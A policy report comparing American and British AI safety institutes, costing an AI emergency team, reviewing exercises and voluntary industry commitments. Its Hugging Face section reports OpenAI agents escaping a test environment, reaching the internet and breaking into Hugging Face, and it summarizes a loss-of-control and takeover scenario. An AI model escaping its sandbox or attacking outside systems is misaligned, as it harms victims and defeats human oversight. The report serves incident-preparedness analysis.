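DSIT (2025), the department's plan for research spending, gives the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The plan describes this as enough to "maintain current operations", but it allows officials to move money between programmes, so the figures could change. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, but the announcement sets no period for that sum. If the Treasury spreads it over the last three years of the plan, the institute will have about £100 million in each of those years.

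DSIT reports in its 2025/26 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which suggests that the American centre has a few dozen people.

| Measure | United States (CAISSI) | United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) |
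|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Departmental decision, no statute | Departmental directorate, no statute |
| Yearly money | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | £60 million planned, before the new £120 million |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Completed testing | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 models |
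| Power over releases | None of its own | None of its own |
| Position in late 2026 | Acting head, informal reporting to the White House | Ties to the cyber agency and the prime minister's office |

ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, and Transformer puts it at about one-sixth. The loan explains most of the difference between the two estimates. The two totals of completed tests are not directly comparable either, because a single model may go through several evaluations.

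Political support better explains why the British institute has had more money and apparently more influence than the American centre, because their legal forms are too similar to account for the difference. Britain has few frontier developers, so a respected testing body is one of its main ways to influence the industry. The comparison leaves out part of the American effort, since the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories pay for their own work on AI. Still, the British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, while the American centre's director briefed people who did not have to act on what he told them.

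Neither institute's main job is responding to emergencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six functions for the American centre, including voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and coordination with other agencies, but none of them is incident response. Britain has started to fund incident response separately. Its 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

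### What a small response team might cost

A minimal standing team for AI emergencies in the United States could include six planners and twelve evaluators. Keeping one person on call at all times takes 168 hours a week, the equivalent of 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six after allowing for leave and training. The six planners could share this duty and keep the plan up to date. The evaluators could work in groups of four, one group each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

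Few unit costs have been published for this kind of work, so every unit cost in the table is an assumption. The salary figures include an allowance for benefits.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed unit cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 6 | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| Evaluators | 12 | $400,000 | $4.8 million |
| Discussion exercises | 2 | $150,000 | $0.3 million |
| Full rehearsal | 1 | $700,000 | $0.7 million |
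| Secure computing | 64 AI chips, all year | $6 per chip per hour | $3.4 million |
| Travel, clearances and legal advice | | 10% of the above | $1.1 million |
| Total | | | $11.8 million |

The British figures provide a rough check. A budget worth about $80 million for just over 100 technical staff is a little under $0.8 million each, including computing, grants and all other costs. At that rate, a team of 18 would cost about $14 million, which is close enough to suggest that the assumptions are not far too low.

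The evaluators' pay affects the total cost most. If the government had to pay each of the twelve evaluators $1 million, roughly five times the federal pay cap, the total would be nearly $20 million. Borrowing all of them from other agencies would reduce the team's own budget by $4.8 million, but those agencies would still pay them.

Even the cheaper version would cost more than the centre's whole $10 million appropriation, which already has to cover its standards work and testing. The $17 million increase requested for 2027 could pay for the team and leave about $5 million, but NIST wants that increase for other things, including studies of Chinese models. If the government expects the centre to take on emergencies within its present budget, it is in effect asking the centre to drop some of its other work.

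### Whether money keeps useless offices alive

A secure budget can also keep an office open after it has stopped being useful. In the 1970s, Congress was still appropriating roughly $80 million to $100 million a year for civil defence while the shelter supplies were spoiling. An AI team with guaranteed money could likewise spend years testing for dangers that companies had already dealt with, while its plan went out of date. Emergency planners are especially hard to judge because even a good team may have nothing to respond to for years.

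The permanent staff should have reliable funding, and the rest of the budget should depend on work that others can use. Congress could ask for a current plan, a completed exercise and a list of faults that developers fixed after testing. Published reports on new models provide some evidence of this kind. According to Transformer, the reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The comparison is useful, but it may miss classified findings or problems that a developer fixed quietly.

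A similar argument supports adding duties slowly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving the centre new responsibilities only along with the staff, computing and funding to carry them out. The proposal would eventually require the centre to test the most capable models before release. But if the centre missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model anyway. This rule would protect companies from a slow agency, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in avoiding long delays. It would also let Congress weaken the safety check just by underfunding the centre.

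### Signs of underfunding

Funding problems often appear first in the budget text. A sum described as "up to" an amount can shrink without a vote, and a loan covers salaries only until it runs out. An authorization far above the actual appropriation may mean that Congress supports the idea but is less willing to fund it. A level yearly budget is effectively a cut when the number of models to test keeps rising.

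Other signs appear in the work itself. Planners also handle daily correspondence, evaluators wait for computing time, and the lead agency postpones an exercise because its partners won't pay for travel. Seconded staff return to their own organizations and nobody replaces them. Developers start to release models before the government has finished testing them.

It is harder to tell why an office has stopped publishing. It may lack staff, but the American centre apparently stopped because officials told it to. The number of evaluations an office has completed since it stopped publishing, and the number of its technical posts that are vacant, help distinguish the two causes. If testing continues and the posts are filled, more money is unlikely to bring the reports back.

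## Testing the plan and revising it

An exercise shows whether the people an agency pays for could carry out its plan. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through an emergency. In a fuller rehearsal, they make the calls, open the emergency centre and move the equipment. It is far better to learn lessons in either kind of exercise than in a real emergency, provided that someone acts on the results.

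### From a scenario to a revised plan

In each cycle, the lead agency chooses a scenario, runs the exercise and records the gaps it exposed. It then assigns each gap to a named person with a deadline, checks that the person has closed it, and revises the plan.

Suppose a duty officer in an AI exercise calls a developer at two in the morning and reaches a recorded message. The observers write down that the government has no night-time number for anyone who can shut a model down. The lead agency gives one planner six weeks to collect such numbers from the largest developers. After six weeks, a colleague calls each number at night. If people with the right authority answer, the gap is closed and the numbers go into the plan. If the observers had written "improve communication with industry" instead, nobody could have checked whether it had happened.

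FEMA's exercise guidance already calls for an improvement plan that lists each correction, the organization responsible and a deadline, but agencies often stop after writing down the gaps. An exercise has its own budget and a fixed date, while agencies with other priorities have to pay for the corrections from their ordinary budgets. The staff who run the exercise usually have no authority over those agencies. The most serious gaps, such as a dispute over who is in charge, need a decision from senior officials who may not have attended. Agencies also tend to keep critical reports confidential, so nobody outside can press them to act.

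### Three exercises before real disasters

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Invented emergency | Real event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | July 2004 | About 300 federal, state, local and volunteer officials in Louisiana | A slow hurricane floods New Orleans and kills more than 60,000 people | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 |
| Cygnus | October 2016 | About 950 people from British ministries, the health service and local bodies | An influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths | Covid-19, from early 2020 |
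| Crimson Contagion | January to August 2019 | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, tribes, hospitals and companies | An influenza pandemic makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000 | Covid-19, from early 2020 |

The Hurricane Pam exercise was more a planning workshop than a test of a finished plan. FEMA paid a contractor to supply the scenario, and officials drafted parts of a response plan as they worked through it. They estimated that Louisiana would need about 1,000 shelters, of which it had found 784. They largely left open how people without cars would get out of the city before the storm. FEMA then postponed several follow-up workshops because it lacked money. According to later testimony, one of them was short about $15,000 in travel funds.

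The plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived thirteen months later, but parts of it helped. Medical teams used the temporary treatment sites that the participants had designed, and state wildlife officers followed the outline for rescuing people by boat. Traffic out of the city also moved well, though mainly because the state had revised its road plan after a real hurricane in September 2004. But tens of thousands of people without transport remained in the city, and the buses FEMA had promised took days to arrive in large numbers.

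The official report on Cygnus, finished in July 2017, concluded that British plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, several of them about care homes and about local bodies that had each planned alone. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had completed eight of the 22 by June 2020. From late 2018, ministers moved staff from pandemic work to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. One of the completed items, a draft law on emergency powers, helped the government write the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020.

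Britain would still have been poorly prepared for Covid-19 if it had closed all 22 gaps, because Cygnus began with influenza already widespread and nobody had to rehearse containing a new virus through testing and tracing. A smaller British exercise earlier in 2016, about a coronavirus from the Middle East, had raised questions about containment. An agency that repeats one familiar scenario can miss the important gaps even if it closes every gap it finds.

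The Crimson Contagion exercise exposed confusion about which federal agency was in charge and whether the health department had the money and powers to lead. States did not know whom to ask for supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks. The draft report of October 2019 was marked not for disclosure, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* the following March. The last part of the exercise took place only about five months before the first American case of Covid-19, which was too little time to rebuild the mask industry. Settling who was in charge required only a decision, but the White House was still changing the lead in March 2020.

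In each case, officials mostly closed the gaps that one office could close alone, for example by drafting a bill or designing a treatment site, and left open those that required money or agreement among several bodies. These three exercises are famous because disasters followed them, and few people investigate an emergency that went well because of a rehearsal, so the three probably make exercises look less useful than they are.

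### Plans that could not work

The sociologist Lee Clarke gives a less charitable explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argues that organizations write some plans mainly to reassure the public, and that these "fantasy documents" could not work as written. His examples include American civil defence plans for nuclear war, the oil industry's plans before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground for handling a large spill in Alaska, and the evacuation plan for a nuclear power station on Long Island.

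According to Clarke, planners who have no experience of an event base such plans on another event that looks similar. For instance, they treat flight from a reactor accident as if it were an evacuation before a storm. The comparison turns something nobody understands into a list of manageable tasks, and many of the planners believe in their work. Clarke does not think all plans are like this. The danger is greatest when nobody has relevant experience and an organization needs the public to accept a risky activity. A plan for an AI system that escapes human control could easily meet both conditions.

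Defenders of planning reply that it is useful even when the plan fails, because people get to know their counterparts and practise making decisions together. New York's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 supports this view. The city lost its emergency operations centre that day. Within days its staff had set up a new one on a Hudson River pier, where they had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise on the 12th. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the response, gave much of the credit to relationships and habits formed before the attacks.

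The reply is convincing but incomplete, because those benefits reach only the people who take part and fade as those people change jobs. They also don't help residents who accepted a hazard because an unworkable plan had reassured them. But Clarke's critics are mainly defending rehearsal, and a serious rehearsal is also the best way to expose the kind of plan he describes. If nobody has rehearsed an AI plan, its users have no evidence that it would work, and they haven't made the contacts that might help if it failed.

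### AI scenarios and the first exercises

Wasil and colleagues describe scenarios that could be adapted for AI exercises. They divide the government's task into detecting a threat, passing the warning to the right officials and responding in time, and the scenarios show how each part could fail. In the loss-of-control scenario, a developer uses its newest model to automate its own research. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but managers refuse because they fear a competitor. Worried employees do not know whom in government to contact. A junior official who hears from them may not know where to send the warning, and a senior official may not see why faster AI research threatens national security.

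The paper recommends that in the first 48 hours after such a warning, the government halt work on the model, secure its weights and call experts together. Participants in an exercise would soon have to ask which official can order a private company to stop, and under what law. Exercises for the other two scenarios need to start before the theft or release, because nobody can recall model weights once a thief has them or a developer has published them. They could start with an intelligence report that a foreign government is planning a theft, or with a scientist who objects to a release.

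These scenarios are written stories rather than rehearsals, and they rest on disputed assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The paper calls its most detailed account of an AI takeover quite unlikely. Low probability matters less in an exercise than in a forecast, because even an unlikely scenario can reveal that a plan is missing a telephone number.

The government's own AI exercises have dealt with cybersecurity. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA programme in which officials and companies plan together, held two tabletop exercises in 2024. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) reports that Microsoft hosted the first in northern Virginia in June and Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second. CISA planned to use the results in a playbook by the end of 2024, and it published one on 14 January 2025.

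The playbook contains one checklist for reporting an attack in progress and another for reporting a new vulnerability. It also explains what the agency does with the information and which legal protections cover it (CISA, 2025). Much of the text drew on comments from the two exercises, and officials went from the first exercise to a written procedure in about seven months. It helped that CISA owned the document and could finish it without a vote or a larger budget. But the procedure is voluntary, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using it in a serious incident.

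In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which ask companies to prepare, monitor, respond and then assess how they did. But in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) consider the country's preparation for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped, noting that existing rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems.

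### What became of the Action Plan's tasks

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended several steps to prepare for AI incidents, four of which can be compared with the public record.

| Task | Lead | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI to the standards, procedures and equipment of incident-response teams | NIST | Workshop in May 2026, with guidance still to be written |
| Revise CISA's response playbooks for AI, and require security chiefs to consult AI officials | None named | No revised version apparent |
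| Encourage the sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence director | Partly covered by the clearinghouse launched in July 2026 |
| Set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security | Draft memo under review in February 2026, no opening apparent |

NIST's task was at an early stage nearly ten months after the plan came out. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed updating existing guidance for attacks on AI systems and separately addressing harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. This separation is sensible because a security team trained to repel intruders may not know how to handle a model that misbehaves on its own. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, discussed how NIST might amend its standard guide to incident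 response. A response team could not yet have followed any of these ideas in an emergency.

The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse may have superseded the planned information-sharing centre. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a CISA official, said there was "ongoing policy dialogue" about the centre, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted to get the design right so that industry would not form "a separate, parallel group". Five months later the White House announced Gold Eagle, which also includes providers of essential services, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It does much of what the centre was meant to do, but Treasury leads it rather than Homeland Security.

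Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, found that the administration's approach to security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan. A task can therefore look abandoned while another body is doing it, or look complete because a similar project exists. It is more useful to check whether a company with an urgent warning knows where to send it.

There has been more activity on the plan as a whole. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations at the end of August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and found too little public information to judge the other 33. Agencies had made the most progress on recommendations that only required publishing a document. The review does not rate the incident-response tasks separately, and some of that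 work may be secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accident tested coordination between companies and the government. The OpenAI models that escaped during a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from two accounts. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, draws on a co-founder of Hugging Face and unnamed people familiar with the investigation. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, summarizes OpenAI's own report. OpenAI said the first account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

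| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test reached the open internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| About 9 July | An agent tried to leave its test environment | Unclear |
| 11 to 13 July | The break-in took place | Hugging Face, which contained it without knowing its source |
| Mid-July | The FBI learned of the break-in | Hugging Face and the FBI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI system | The public, but without OpenAI's name |
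| 16 to 20 July | OpenAI realized that its own agent was responsible | OpenAI |
| About 20 July | The two companies first discussed the incident | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, including the signs from May | The public |

Hugging Face responded well, noticing the attack, stopping it and announcing it within a week. OpenAI was slower to respond. A team there had seen models reach the internet 46 days before the break-in began, and the company later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Those signals are easier to read in hindsight, and OpenAI believes that some of the activity in May was unrelated. Still, the case supports Wasil and colleagues' expectation that a developer's employees would see trouble first. It also shows a limit of the hotline they recommend, because employees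 will not call the government about a problem they have not recognized as important.

OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, but the public accounts give no date for the first contact. Britain's AI Security Institute was studying the models' behaviour by 23 July, according to KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

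No published federal plan clearly specified whom OpenAI should notify. CISA's playbook offered a voluntary channel, but its definition of an incident fits attacks on AI systems better than attacks by them. CISA's mandatory reporting rule was unfinished, and the voluntary framework under the June order was not due until August. The 2016 cyber directive divided the work of responding among federal agencies once they knew of an attack. State or European law may have required a report to a regulator, but that would not necessarily have reached the victim. Hugging Face needed information quickly, and a presentation at the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treats sharing information as a separate activity from formally reporting an incident.

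According to NIST, Hugging Face had sent a speaker to the same workshop for a panel on who should do what when AI agents cause incidents. Two months later, Hugging Face could not find out through its contacts with other specialists whose agent was attacking it. Those contacts were less useful because the company did not know whom to call.

The break-in exposed another gap that a tabletop exercise could have found. According to Business Standard, Hugging Face asked proprietary AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company turned to a Chinese model. Developers could agree in advance on a way for verified response teams to get help from their models during an attack. Someone could then test the arrangement with one request a month.

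### Measures a reader can check

The simplest measure of whether the cycle works is the share of recorded gaps that an agency closes within a year. For Cygnus, only 36 per cent had been closed after more than three and a half years. An agency can easily inflate its share by recording many small gaps and closing those first, so a separate figure for gaps that need another agency's agreement or new money would be useful.

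Closed gaps can also reopen. CSC 2.0 (2025), a project that tracks the advice of a federal commission on cybersecurity, found that the share of 82 recommendations the government had fully carried out fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent in a year. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations once counted as complete no longer were. CSC 2.0 attributes the decline partly to budget cuts and unstable leadership at agencies including CISA. An agency should check its closed gaps again after a year, and after any change of administration.

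| Measure | What to ask for | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Share of gaps with a named person and a date | Gaps assigned to "all agencies" |
| Closure | Share closed within a year, confirmed by someone other than the owner | Under half, or no figures |
| Persistence | Share of closed gaps that are still closed a year later | Nobody has checked |
| Memory | Share of the last exercise's participants still in their posts | Under half |
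| Warning time | Days from the first internal sign to the first call to those affected | Longer than the emergency itself |
| Openness | Months from the exercise to a public summary | No summary, or only a leaked one |

The thresholds in the last column are rough judgements, because no study has established what a good score would be for an AI plan. Warning time is the only one of these measures that can also be taken from a real incident. In the Hugging Face case, it was 55 days counting from the first sign in May, or nine days counting from the start of the break-in, which lasted about three days.

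## Giving companies a reason to keep voluntary commitments

Most promises AI developers have made about how they will respond to the first signs of an incident are voluntary. CSET expects developers to hesitate to report harm because doing so can hurt their reputation. Anyone who wants these promises to last needs to know why companies make them and what later tempts companies to drop them.

### Why firms sign and why they stop

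Companies often sign voluntary commitments to repair a reputation they share with the rest of their industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could fix the problem alone. Jennifer Nash notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

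A voluntary code may lead legislators to delay regulation. It can also help a company in court, since CSET points out that agreed best practices can clarify what counts as "reasonable care". Business customers want some assurance before they build a model into their own products, and safety-minded researchers may prefer an employer with a published policy. A leading company may also support a standard that it already meets and that would be expensive for its rivals to meet.

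King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join the chemical industry's programme, presumably because the industry's bad reputation could hurt them most. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, perhaps to deflect criticism. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a company that joined is safer than one that didn't.

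Most of a company's reasons for signing a voluntary commitment weaken with time. The bill that worried the industry fails, newspapers stop covering the issue, and the executive who made the promise leaves. Keeping the promise may also become harder. When an AI company first promises to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, its models may be far below that threshold, so the promise requires almost no sacrifice. The sacrifice comes later, when a finished model reaches the threshold and a competitor is about to release something similar.

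Some companies never meant to do much to keep their voluntary commitments. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it, and moral hazard, in which a member makes less effort because nobody can see what it does.

### A simple model

A company has a financial reason to keep a commitment if it expects to lose at least as much by breaking it as by keeping it:

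p × L ≥ c + (1 − q) × g

Here p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, L is what the company loses if that happens, and c is the direct cost of keeping the commitment, such as testing and delay. q is the chance that the company's rival keeps the same commitment, and g is the business the company loses if the rival does not.

Suppose a breach has a 0.5 chance (p) of losing the company $80 million (L), an expected loss of $40 million. Keeping the commitment costs $20 million (c), plus $100 million (g) in lost business if the rival doesn't keep its own. If q is the probability that the rival does, the expected loss of business is (1 − q) × $100 million, which can be at most $20 million if keeping the commitment is to cost no more than a breach. The company therefore keeps its promise only while it thinks the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. In general, the threshold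 is 1 − (pL − c)/g.

| Change from the example | New figures | Lowest q at which the company keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 0.80 |
| Outside audits make detection likelier | p = 0.9 | 0.48 |
| A penalty doubles the loss | L = 160 | 0.40 |
| Audits and the penalty together | p = 0.9, L = 160 | Any q will do |
| Shared tests halve the cost | c = 10 | 0.70 |
| Competition becomes fiercer | g = 200 | 0.90 |
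| Outsiders lose access to the company | p = 0.2 | No q is high enough |

Audits and penalties work best together because the expected penalty for a breach is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. They do little to deter a company if a bad audit result has no consequences, or if nobody would notice a breach that carries a heavy penalty.

Coordination, by contrast, can raise q without changing any other number. Suppose two identical companies have the original figures. Each will keep the promise if it is sure the other will, because 40 is more than 20, and break it if it is sure the other will, because 40 is less than 120. Either situation can last, so two companies that would both prefer to keep a promise may still break it because each suspects the other will. Proof that the other company is complying could be enough to prevent this.

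Voluntary commitments are harder to sustain with more competitors. If a company has five rivals and loses business when any one of them breaks the promise, each rival must be about 96 per cent likely to keep it for there to be an 80 per cent chance that all five do (0.956^5 ≈ 0.80), assuming they decide independently. In practice, one defection may cause others, which makes an industry-wide promise even more fragile.

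The model leaves out a good deal. Executives can only guess at p and q, and a company can often avoid openly breaking its policy by rewriting it first. L may shrink if several companies break the promise together, since each gets less of the blame. The formula counts only the company's own losses, although an accident with frontier AI could do more damage than any company could pay for. Some people also keep a safety rule because they believe in it, which the formula doesn't account for.

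### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's main trade association set up Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for poor performance by the time King and Lenox wrote.

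King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They averaged these scores to give each firm a rating that did not penalize it just for being large or making an inherently dirty product.

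Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, although this method reveals little here because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. After 1990, improvement accelerated among non-members but not among members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association's before-and-after figures can be very misleading.

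Members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But economists later followed 3,278 plants to 2001, corrected for firms' choice to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

The programme did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more than before, and that this harm fell once the programme was in place. If members got that benefit without cutting pollution faster, they had little reason to do more. AI companies could face the same temptation, because a published safety policy may reassure customers whether or not the company follows it.

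Safety at the plants may have improved more than pollution did. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among the studies in which self-regulation improved performance. A larger improvement in safety would make sense, because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

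The industry responded to its critics by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an outside body.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Both results fit the formula if audits raised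 p while L stayed low. A simpler explanation also fits: the auditors mostly checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted.

### When voluntary programmes do better

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations under a federal programme. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely to keep it if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

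The study also found that plants followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. The simple model would not predict this, because a threat should only raise L. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a company that signs because it wants to behave well may keep its commitment when nobody is checking, while one that signs under pressure may do just enough to relieve it. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

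*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, reports a more favourable result. Among about 3,700 American facilities, those that joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, complied better with government regulations. To be certified, a plant must set targets, train its staff and pass an outside audit. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the standard works because good management benefits the plant itself and deals with the causes of violations, which lowers c in the formula.

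Their result does not necessarily contradict the failure of certification in the chemical industry, because the two literatures measured different things. ISO 14001 helped companies obey laws that inspectors already enforced. The later studies of Responsible Care tested whether certification reduced emissions and accidents in general. Neither Potoski and Prakash nor Short and Toffel show that a voluntary programme works without a law behind it. This gap matters for frontier AI because many company promises go beyond what the law requires.

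### How the nuclear operators' institute has lasted

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The accident had convinced them that one operator's mistakes could end the whole industry. INPO still exists, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

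About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant, watches the staff at work and grades the results. Many of the reviewers are specialists on loan from other operators, so they know what to look for and bring useful ideas home. The reports are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

The grades go to the chief executives, who learn at a closed yearly meeting how their plants compare. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of the peers whose opinion he or she may care about most. INPO can also take its criticism to a company's board. In 1987 federal regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO's president later told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its two top executives soon left.

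The operators own a mutual insurer that requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond the owner's insurance cover, so one company's carelessness can cost all the others money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs all this up with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox, drawing on work by the political scientist Joseph Rees, call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could use the threat of closure sparingly because everyone knew it was real. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

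Most nuclear companies in 1979 were also local monopolies with regulated prices, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless one. In the worked example, a company keeps its promise whatever its rivals do once g falls to 20. But INPO has survived the introduction of competitive electricity markets in much of the country, so the lack of competition can't be the whole explanation.

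American reactors went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the commission had also tightened its rules and operators earn more when their plants run steadily. INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the federal inspectors had caught the damage.

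### What frontier AI has and lacks

| Feature | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | Every US operator belongs | About a dozen have safety frameworks |
| Limited competition | Mostly local monopolies at first | Direct competition at home and with China |
| Shared reputation | One accident threatened them all | Partly, though a rival's accident can also win customers |
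| Peer review | Visits about every two years | No regular system apparent |
| Pressure among chief executives | Yearly comparison of grades | No common grades |
| Insurance | Mutual insurer considers grades | No comparable insurer apparent |
| Regulator | Can close a plant | No federal licensing of models |

Frontier AI clearly has the small group but, at best, only parts of the rest. Six leading companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that CSET thinks could help its members share information and give national security agencies a single point of contact. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025 and published the results, so rivals can review one another. But this was a single exercise that both companies volunteered for, and it puts no pressure on a company that doesn't want to take part.

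The American and British testing institutes could act as outside reviewers, but they can't shut anything down. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic give companies some reason to fear the government. They are a weaker incentive than a regulator's standing powers, though, because a company can't tell which breach would trigger them. New state and European laws add penalties for some breaches.

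The most capable models therefore depend heavily on promises with little backing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six AI governance arrangements and rates voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, but considers them the form of governance that actually operates for these models. One person made the ratings, so the ranking is only an informed opinion.

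The administration might let the industry build something closer to INPO. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Its success would depend less on the standards than on who can inspect members and what happens after a bad report. If companies assess themselves and nobody can punish them, the organisation will resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO.

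### The antitrust objection

Such an organisation would also have to comply with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering possible benefits. In other cases they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. If AI developers agreed not to release models above a certain capability until everyone had passed a test, a court might well treat the agreement as a limit on output.

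Good intentions are not a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition was the danger.

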